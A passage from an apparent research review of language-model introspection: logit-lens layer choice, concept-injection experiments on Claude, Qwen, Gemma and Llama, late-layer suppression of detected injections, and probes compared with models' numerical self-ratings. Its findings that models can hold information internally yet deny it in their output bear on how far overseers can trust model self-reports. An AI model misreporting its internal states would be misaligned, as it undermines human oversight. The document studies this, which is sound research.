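A rule that stops when the top token is the same at two layers in a row stops at layer 3 and outputs "Japan", which is wrong. Requiring three layers in a row gives the same wrong answer at layer 4, as does a KL threshold of 0.03. A probability threshold of 0.9 gives the correct answer, "yen", but only at the last layer, so it saves no computation.

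"Japan" is the most interesting entry in the table for someone studying how the model reaches its answer. The prediction depth is 5, so a researcher who read only from layer 5 onwards would miss it. Stopping at layer 3 is an error for early exit but useful for interpretation, so a rule tuned for one purpose may not work for the other.

### The measured depth depends on the threshold

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can change the result. Hollowell used short stories to compute a direction for each of 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At every layer, Hollowell projected these directions onto the 256,000-token vocabulary and, for the 140 emotions whose name is a single token, recorded the rank of that token. The emotions count as readable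 once the median rank meets the threshold.

In both versions of the 27-billion-parameter model, which have 46 layers, the answer was:

| Required median rank | First layer that meets it | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 23 | 50% |
| Top 1,000 | 29 | 63% |
| Top 100 | 34 | 74% |

All three rows describe the same directions in the same model. The contrast between model sizes also depends on the threshold. If a word counts as readable when it ranks in the top 10,000, the smaller models' emotion words are readable from the first layer. Their median rank there is between 3,700 and 5,100, so with a threshold of 1,000 the words would become readable later in those models too.

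Hollowell also measured when the emotions reach their later arrangement, by comparing the table of similarities between emotions at each layer with the table at layer 31. Layer 23 was the first at which the agreement reached 0.97 and held for three layers. This result depended much less on the choice of threshold than the start of readability did, since thresholds from 0.95 to 0.98 moved it by at most one layer. The two results coincide only under the loosest of the three vocabulary thresholds, and are 11 layers apart under the strictest.

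### Reading from a stable band

One remedy is to read from a range of layers that excludes the last few. One such rule drops the last m layers, finds the longest run in which neighbouring layers differ by less than τ, and uses all the layers in that run.

Using a range of layers makes the result depend less on one layer that happens to score unusually well or badly. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model, the correlation between one axis of Hollowell's emotion directions and human ratings of arousal was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. That difference is almost as large as the increase Hollowell measured between the smallest and largest base models. In other studies, the exact layer hardly matters. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a broad plateau of good layers for its probes and could not distinguish layer 23 from layers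 23 and 24 together. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) counts every layer within 0.01 of the best score as near-best. On multiple-choice questions, the best layer of a decoder model was in the first third of the stack only 45.8% of the time, but that third always contained a near-best layer.

Leaving out the final layers, which reshape the vector to predict the next token, can also change a conclusion. Across the later layers Hollowell sampled, the arrangement of emotions was less stable in the 27-billion-parameter base model (0.949) than in the other five models (0.992 to 0.993). Dropping only the last layer raised that model's stability to 0.994 and removed two apparent effects, one of model size and one of instruction tuning. Hollowell recommends repeating such comparisons with one layer dropped at a time. This is safer than always leaving out the same number of final layers, m, because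 the number of affected layers varies.

A stable reading is not necessarily informative, however. A Jacobian lens aimed at Ouro's final output returned only punctuation for three loops, which would satisfy many stability rules. Reporting only the longest stable band may also miss a short step. In the calculation where Claude Opus 4.5 reached 21 and then 42, a single reading averaged over both stages would not distinguish them. A researcher looking for a sequence of steps would do better to report every stable band.

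A band rule should therefore be tested on prompts with a known intermediate step, such as "Japan" in the currency question, by measuring how often the chosen band contains that step. The result should be compared with that of a simple alternative, such as always reading at two thirds of the depth. The researcher should choose the signal, τ and m on one set of prompts and test them unchanged on another. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure for a single layer. It selects layer 19 on validation data and freezes the choice before testing. It also reports the whole curve, which shows that layers 16 to 23 do about equally well.

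Running the same search on random directions would show how often a stable band appears by chance. Varying τ would show whether the band's edges move as much as Hollowell's did. A band that passes these tests shows only where a reading is steady, and an intervention is still needed to find out whether the model uses what the band contains.

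## Concept injection in Qwen: denial in the output, detection in the middle layers

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a concept that a researcher has added to its vectors. In one experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B nearly always answered "no", although the logit lens showed "yes" as almost certain a few layers earlier. Either the last layers suppress a correct report, or the lens is inaccurate at the layers before them.

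### Lindsey's experiments on Claude

A language model's reports about its inner states are weak evidence of those states, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used concept injection to create a known state in the model, so that the model's answer can be checked against it.

Lindsey used the prompt "Tell me about [word]" to compute a direction for each of 50 words. Anthropic's researchers later used the same method in their J-space experiments. In the test prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey added a concept's direction at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

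Lindsey counts an answer as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training text did so is accurate but not grounded.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's own written words. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea, and infers that something is wrong, fails this test.
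- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact about its state before it reports it. If injecting "love" merely makes "love" the likeliest word after "I am thinking about", the model has not recognised anything.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last criterion. A direction for "bread" should make a model more likely to write "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model answer "yes" to a question about injections.

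A trial counted as a success if Claude reported an injection, named the concept, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Random directions worked much less well. Even when Lindsey scaled them to the length of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

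Claude failed to report the injected concept in most trials. When "ocean" was injected, it once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced this answer even though Claude denied detecting it. Stronger injections made Claude ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

### Injecting only the first turn

In Lindsey's main test, the injection continues while Claude answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed it before asking the question. Their method relies on the way transformers store earlier text. At every position, each attention block computes a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. Models keep these in a cache so that they don't have to recompute them for every new token. The experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B,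 which has 64 layers, had four steps:

1. Run a fixed first exchange through the model, adding the concept's direction at layers 21 to 42.
2. Save the keys and values, and stop adding the direction.
3. Append a second message that asks about an injection, and begin the model's reply with "The answer is".
4. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

The text is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer must come from the cache. The model also can't have detected the injection from something odd in its own writing, because it hasn't written anything yet.

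An earlier blog post on the same model, *small models can introspect too* (Vogel, 2025), found that injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" only slightly, from 0.150% to 0.522%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged over nine concepts, with ten versions of each concept's vector. In some runs, the first message also included a document that explained how attention gives later positions access to earlier vectors and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

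| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Approximate change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 4.4 |

The last column, calculated from the average probabilities, shows that the document increased the injection's effect as well as making the model more likely to say "yes" in general. If the injection had still added only 0.4 to the log-odds, it would have raised the probability from 0.8% to 1.2%.

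Other prompts don't fit the explanation that the model has to learn that introspection is possible before it can do it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of document. They measured accuracy by averaging the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%. With the explanatory document, accuracy was 70% when the model was given the true description and 84% when it was falsely told that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accompanied by meaningless Latin filler, also gave 84%. The vague question is easier to answer without introspection, since a concept can be prominent without the model recognising that anyone put it there.

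### "Yes" at layer 60

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the position of the answer, adding up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是. Although the injection ended at layer 42, it had no visible effect on this total until about layer 48. The gap between injected and ordinary runs was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. That probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The same pattern appeared with other prompts, and two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, also showed a drop at the end.

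A separate test asked which concept the researchers had injected. The model saw a numbered list of the nine concepts, in shuffled order, plus "no injection", and had to answer with a number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the probabilities of the digits at each layer, left out "no injection", and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the predicted one:

I = H(prediction) − H(prediction | injected concept)

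With nine equally common concepts, mutual information is 0 bits if the predictions are unrelated to the injections and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if they are always right. With the true description of the experiment, it was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. Obtaining 1.05 bits is equivalent to narrowing nine possibilities down to about four. The highest value for any prompt was 1.66 bits, or about three possibilities. Mutual information peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then fell, much like the probability of "yes".

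The average hides large differences between concepts. These are some of the results at layer 62 with the explanatory document:

| Concept | Predicted when injected | Average rate of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model predicted "programming" or "truth" three quarters of the time, so its near-perfect scores for these two concepts partly reflect a general tendency to choose them. Its specialisation in code may explain why it favours "programming". But a fixed tendency would give zero mutual information, and the model predicted "love" eight times as often when that concept was injected as it did on average. Some information about the injected concept therefore survives in the cache.

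### Control questions

An injection might disturb the model and make any "no" less certain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore asked other questions after the same injections. Answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to four confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection. With the explanatory document, the answer about the injection shifted more, by 39.1 points.

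Questions with obvious answers are a weak control, because a large general push towards "yes" could barely change the probability of an answer about which the model is almost certain. Adding 3 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 95%, but raises one of 0.01% only to 0.2%. Comparing logits is fairer. In another experiment, reported in *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used logits to compare the shift towards "yes" on an injection question with the shift on factual questions, in 40 combinations of layer and strength. At the first layer and the highest strength, the logits rose by 3.19 on the injection question and 3.22 on the factual questions. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all the combinations, so what looked like detection was a general shift towards "yes".

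In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the same correlation for Llama-3.1-8B, using a control question about whether 1 + 1 = 3, but take it as confirmation that the model is sensitive to the injection. This seems backwards, because if an injection pushes the model equally towards "yes" on the arithmetic question, a "yes" to the question about the injection is no evidence of detection.

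A push of constant size can't explain the results in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because the effect depended strongly on the document. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors raised "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concepts. This rules out the size of the change as the explanation, but not a side effect of meaningful directions, which later layers are more likely to respond to than random ones.

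The document had the opposite effect in Llama-3.3-70B, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then said "yes" in 97% of the runs without an injection. The 37.9% and 97% figures imply that it said "yes" in about 73% of the runs with an injection, so injecting a concept made the model less likely to report one. The document seems to have led Llama to report injections regardless of what its vectors contained. The document helped in Qwen2.5-72B, but other documents helped about as much.

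### A suppressed report or a reading error

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the drop after layer 62 as suppression, and suggest that training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. But a probability of nearly 100% at layer 60 need not mean that the model had reached the answer "yes". An invented example shows how the constant bias that Belrose and colleagues found in the logit lens could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the last four layers always lower the score of "yes" by 8 relative to "no":

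| Run | Lead of "yes" at layer 60 | Probability | Lead at the output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 5 | 99.3% | −3 | 4.7% |
| No injection | −1 | 26.9% | −9 | 0.01% |

The injection makes a difference of 6 at both depths, so the last layers have affected both runs equally, even though a strong signal seems to collapse on a plot of probabilities. The fall in mutual information is harder to explain by a constant preference for "no", since the answers in that test are digits. But mutual information is also calculated from probabilities, and it would fall if the last layers simply brought the digits' scores closer together.

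Three further tests would help distinguish suppression from a reading error. The simplest is to plot the difference in log-odds between injected and ordinary runs at every layer, which shrinks only if signal is really lost. A second is to apply the lens to other questions that the model answers with "no". If the lens also gives "yes" for these at layer 60, the lens is at fault. The most direct is to intervene on the late layers. If the model then reports injections when there are some and still says "no" when there are none, the late layers were suppressing a correct report.

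In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) made the second kind of comparison in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They selected trials in which the model denied an injection that had taken place. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without an injection, and it fell again in the late layers. On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", injections mostly lowered the ratio or left it unchanged. A lens that inflates the ratio after every injection can't explain this contrast.

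Lederman and Mahowald also told Qwen3-235B that they could give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had any. At layer 30 and the highest injection strength, it said "yes" in 29% of coherent answers. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said "yes" in 16.3%. Both rates were lower than for the real question, but they show that an injection makes the model more willing to accept strange claims in this format. Applying the logit lens to these questions would show whether the "yes" in the middle layers is specific to injections.

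The best evidence for suppression comes from interventions on Google's Gemma3-27B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the direction along which the model represents refusal. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without any false alarms. The unmodified model must therefore have contained information that distinguished runs with an injected concept from runs without one, but usually failed to report it. Nobody has tried these interventions on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the drop in the final layers could still have another cause.

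Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism using transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward block with many separate features. They found "gate" features that promote "no" by default and are most active when there is no injection. During an injection, many earlier features, each responding to certain directions, become more active and suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates still worked after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

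The training that follows pretraining also matters, and appears to make reports of injections more discriminating as well as rarer. Without it, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something has changed without identifying what. In tests with 821 concepts, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones appeared later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. When the injection stopped before the answer began,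 the model detected it about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less for injections at the middle and later layers. So the correct names in Lindsey's experiment may come largely from the injection continuing to push the model towards the word.

This explanation doesn't apply directly to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the injection had already stopped and the answer was a digit from a shuffled list. Lederman and Mahowald object that the digits show only that the concept persists in the cache, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and their own results support it, since mutual information was highest with a prompt that left detection at chance. Across their 24 prompts, mutual information and sensitivity to injections had a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation wasn't significant in either of the larger models. The intermediate-concept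 swaps in Claude's J-space raise the same issue, because they change what the model names without showing that it has noticed a change.

Macar and colleagues also found that detection and identification rely mostly on different layers. Lederman and Mahowald have become more cautious about what detection involves. When an injected model read a transcript of another model, at many layers it was as likely to report an injection in the other model as in itself. At the remaining layers it reported its own injection more often, which an earlier version of their paper treated as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after finding that longer questions about the model itself lowered the reporting rate as much as questions about the other model did.

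In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none. The model had to answer with the token's label or "none", rather than "yes" or "no". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right label in 44% to 66% of injected trials. Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. One or two "router" heads supply the position, and 32 earlier "gate" heads affect whether the model reports one. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads supplied the position. A model can therefore have the answer available at a late stage without giving it.

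They also argue that the mechanism responds to what they injected and not merely to a disturbance, because random directions of the same length led to the right label in less than 7% of trials. But the comparison is uneven, because they kept the 300 concepts that worked best out of a large vocabulary and did not select the random directions. Many ordinary concepts fail on this task too. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which random directions did nearly as well as concepts. OLMo 3 32B had to identify which of nine sentences the injection had altered. With injections at layer 6, it was right in 32.6% of trials for random directions and 42.8% for concepts, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

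### Available before the model can report it

Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the vector at the answer position, and compared the probe's choice with the model's own at several stages of pretraining. They made each injected vector four times as long as a typical vector.

| Model and injection layer | Probe at layer 24 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
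| After 8.4 billion training tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

In the first row, the information is almost perfectly decodable, but the model answers at chance. Suppression is unlikely to explain this, because a model so early in pretraining hasn't been trained how to talk about itself. Probes did better than chance even on networks with random weights, because attention passes traces of a large disturbance to later positions regardless of what the network has learned. A decodable trace of an injection is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected it. The logit-lens result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is somewhat stronger evidence, because the trace there takes the form of the right answer to a question.

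The second and third rows differ only in the injection layer. A difference in layer may also explain conflicting results for Llama 3.1 405B. An independent researcher tried to repeat Lindsey's experiment on this model with two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and had no successes in 400 trials. Weak injections had no visible effect, and strong ones produced strings of repeated words. The researcher suspected that the ability depends on Anthropic's training. But Lederman and Mahowald found a detection rate of 31.7% in the same model for injections at layer 30. The rate was only 4.3% at layer 70, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept in 0.7% of coherent answers. The failed attempt used layer 84 of 126, to match the best relative depth in Claude, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. It therefore shows that Claude's best depth doesn't transfer to Llama, but it provides little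 evidence about injections at earlier layers.

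## Numerical self-ratings compared with probes

When researchers ask a model to rate its happiness from 0 to 9, they can't check the answer against a known change to its vectors, as they can in concept injection. Anthropic nevertheless uses numerical ratings in its welfare assessments, and other researchers ask models to rate their own confidence or fill in emotion questionnaires. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probes for the same states. The ratings were only weakly related to what the probes measured before the question. After the question, a rating often tracked the probe for a different state more closely than the probe for the state being rated.

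### From digit probabilities to a rating

Martorell and Bianchi tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters: three Llama models, four Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After each of the model's replies, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added the question "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" Similar questions covered interest, focus and impulsivity. The original conversation continued without the questions or ratings, so no rating could influence a later one.

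The digit a model writes is a coarse measure, because a model tends to repeat the same few digits. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the expected digit,

r = Σ i · p(i), for i from 0 to 9

where p(i) is the probability of digit i as the first token of the answer, rescaled so that the ten digits sum to one. If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.1, 5 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 0.4 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 5.2, although the model will most likely write 5.

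The probes were built from each model's answers to 20 to 24 neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad. Each probe is the difference between the mean activations under the two instructions, with every entry divided by its variance so that no single entry dominates. Each probe was read at the layer where it best separated 40 new texts.

Two checks indicate that the probes detect how happy or focused a response sounds. When Martorell and Bianchi steered pairs of responses in opposite directions along a probe, a judge model picked the intended one 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept. Telling a model to respond "in the happiest way possible" also raised its wellbeing score, and similar instructions worked for the other concepts in all but one case.

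### Before and after the question

A rating should reflect the state the model was in before anyone asked about it. Martorell and Bianchi measured that state as the average probe score over the model's last reply. They also read the probe after the question, at the token from which the model produces its digit. The table gives averages over the eight models. The associations are in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the probe score, after allowing for drift over the conversation, so they can be read much like correlations.

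| Concept | Association with the probe before the question | Association with the probe after the question | Change in rating from steering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

Across all 32 combinations of model and concept, the earlier probe score explained 1.0% of the variation in the rating and the later one explained 8.4%. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the earlier probe scores for all three fell.

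To test whether the association depended on the question itself, Martorell and Bianchi read the probe at the same kind of token after the user's real next message. The association almost vanished there (−0.02 to 0.04). The question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with that token. But a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the shift has little to do with being asked about feelings. It may only reflect the model preparing to answer with just a digit.

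The association is stronger after the question partly because the vector at that token already contains the model's preparation for its answer. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may pick up the coming rating as well as the state.

Steering gives more direct evidence about where the rating comes from. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering only the last reply before the question moved that reply's probe score by 9 to 16 standard deviations but changed the rating by at most 0.05 points. Steering from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the effect of steering the whole conversation. The rating apparently depended little on the model's earlier vectors, although they were available through attention. Perhaps the model computed the rating from the text of the conversation, which steering left unchanged.

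### Sensitive but not specific

Steering along a concept's probe throughout the conversation, including the rating question and answer, moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. As a control, Martorell and Bianchi steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions of the same length. The probe had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, one random direction changed the focus rating by 3.96 points, while the focus probe changed it by 0.03, so some steering effects probably don't depend on what the direction means.

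The focus rating in Llama 3.2 3B is the clearest case of a rating that responds to steering along its own probe. Steering along the focus probe moved the rating by 2.77 points, while steering along random directions moved it by at most 0.70. Yet without steering, the rating's association with the focus probe was only 0.03, compared with 0.43 for the interest probe and 0.67 for the wellbeing probe.

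An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose that a model answers the questions about focus and about happiness in the same way, by adding its focus and wellbeing scores to 5:

| Conversation | Focus score | Wellbeing score | Either rating | Either rating after adding 1 to focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| D | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

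Adding 1 to the focus score always raises the rating by 1, so focus clearly affects it. But wellbeing varies twice as much between conversations and therefore dominates the correlations:

| | Focus probe | Wellbeing probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the focus rating | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with the wellbeing rating | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Change in either rating after adding 1 to the score | +1 | +1 |

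The focus rating correlates more strongly with the wrong probe than with its own. The wellbeing rating correlates most strongly with its own probe and so looks specific, although the model computes both ratings in the same way. Something similar may happen in the real models, because steering pushes the scores much further than they normally vary. At the answer token, the scores vary only about a fifth as much as after an ordinary message.

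In the real data, a rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected if the probes were shuffled within each model. Overlap between the probes explains little of this. The similarity of two probes' directions accounted for about 3% of the variation in the associations between ratings and other concepts' probes, and the correlation between the probes' scores accounted for about 11%. Ratings of different concepts had an average correlation of 0.23, although the probe scores at the answer token were almost uncorrelated. A general tendency to give high or low numbers therefore seems to affect several ratings at once.

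Martorell and Bianchi did not test whether steering along the wellbeing probe moves the focus rating as much as steering along the focus probe. Their results therefore show that the correlations lack specificity, but do not establish how specific the causal effects are.

The ratings also depended little on whose state the question was about. A model's rating of itself had an association of 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of "the assistant" and 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings were no more specific to the matching probe.

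### Teaching a model to predict its own labels

A model may do badly on such ratings because nobody has shown it what the scale means. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples to show models the scale. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. The prompt called this label a score of "the activation of your brain". To compute each label, they averaged the model's own vectors over the sentence at one layer, took the dot product with a chosen direction, and assigned 1 if the result was above the median. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence. Its weights were not updated, so it could learn only from the prompt.

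Some of the directions came from logistic regression on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the vectors vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B learned the moral direction fastest and did better on the first components than on later ones, but it still did much worse than a linear classifier with full access to the vectors. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

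They also asked models to produce a given label. The vectors shifted clearly in the requested direction when the models could write their own sentence, but much less when the sentence came from the dataset. In both cases the shift dropped sharply at the last layer, as signals for unspoken concepts often do.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model can predict these labels without consulting its internal state. If sentences about kindness are labelled 1 and sentences about theft 0, the model only needs to recognise kindness. The paper sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce (privileged access), and the model must represent something about those states (second-order computation), beyond merely using them as it does when it classifies the sentiment of a review.

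They tested the first condition with two controls:

- They shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction. The new labels still came from the model's vectors but no longer matched an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the commoner label.
- For the principal components, they trained linear probes on the average of the token vectors at layer 0, before any layer had processed the text. With the same number of examples, these probes matched or beat the model's own predictions.

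The second control is stronger. Shuffling the labels could lower accuracy even in a model with some access to its own state, because a direction fitted to random labels may capture little of the vectors' variation, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that such directions are hard to report. The layer-0 probes show directly that the task doesn't require this access, although the model might still use it.

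*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Singh et al., 2026) reports the same weakness. Models received prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France, then predicted which of three groups their internal preference for the true or the false answer fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Probes given only the layer-0 vectors for "France" and "Rome" reached 50% and 55%.

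The original study also inserted a vector for the false answer while keeping the text constant. The model's report changed, so it could not have been based only on the text. But Singh and colleagues reply that changing the representation of "Rome" would also disturb an ordinary calculation about Rome. They have a related doubt about concept injection, because open models often reported an injection when a prompt had simply told them to be obsessed with a topic.

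Ji-An and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. They wrote that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples, and that its advantage is that researchers can specify exactly which internal quantity a model should report. Singh and colleagues say that their controls don't rule out a better version of the task.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested the control task by having four models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. The models saw only a score after each turn, which they had to maximise. Because the sentence never changed and the prompt didn't explain the score, the text could not reveal the target. The models sometimes moved the score in the right direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The output of a sentiment probe at the middle layer rose even when the scores were random. *Cross-Model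 In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found that other models could move a model's scores about as much as the model itself could. When the sentence was fixed, only three of ten models had any effect, and it was small.

### Models trained on known preferences

Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o an internal property that it couldn't guess from the text by training it to make choices for 100 fictional people with randomly generated preferences that were never stated. According to Singh and colleagues, the model's later reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Reports from a model without this training were uncorrelated with those weights, so common sense could not explain the result.

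Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with the open Qwen3 models to see what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate. Each character has a weight p_i for each of five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training data always chose the option with the higher value of

U(x) = Σ p_i · (x_i − min_i)/(max_i − min_i)

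Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights that the model actually used from its choices. In separate prompts, they asked it to report the weights as numbers from −100 to 100. In the 32-billion-parameter model, good choices came well before accurate reports:

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
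| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between these two points, the layers that mattered for the preferences shifted five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for the model's existing question-answering mechanisms to use it. Consistent with this, a further experiment found that Qwen3-14B never learned to report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers, but reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

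They then tested whether accurate reports share more of their computation with the choices than inaccurate ones do. They took the models from the two points in training and taught each of them 32 new characters, one at a time, using a small set of additional weights called an adapter. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The reports relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. The choices also relied most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others.

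They confirmed the difference by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is better evidence for a common cause than a correlation between reports and behaviour would be. But all the accurate models started from the later point in training and the inaccurate ones from the earlier point, so some of the difference in similarity could come from the additional training rather than from accuracy. The scores also overlap too much to tell whether an individual model is accurate, and Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

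Shared computation may not be introspection either. The model could have learned that a character dislikes noisy washing machines, as it might learn any other fact, and used that fact for both tasks. The experiment also concerns stable preferences, whereas Martorell and Bianchi asked about a passing state.

### When a rating and a probe disagree

The choices in the preference experiment provide a standard for judging the reports. Nothing comparable exists for a model's happiness, so a disagreement between rating and probe does not show which one is wrong. If their errors are independent, the correlation between them is

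corr(rating, probe) = corr(rating, state) × corr(probe, state)

A correlation of 0.1 between a self-rating and a probe could come from a poor rating and a perfect probe (0.1 × 1), a perfect rating and a poor probe (1 × 0.1), or two mediocre measures (0.32 × 0.32). A strong correlation can also mislead, because the rating and the probe may both follow the tone of the conversation without either measuring the model's state.

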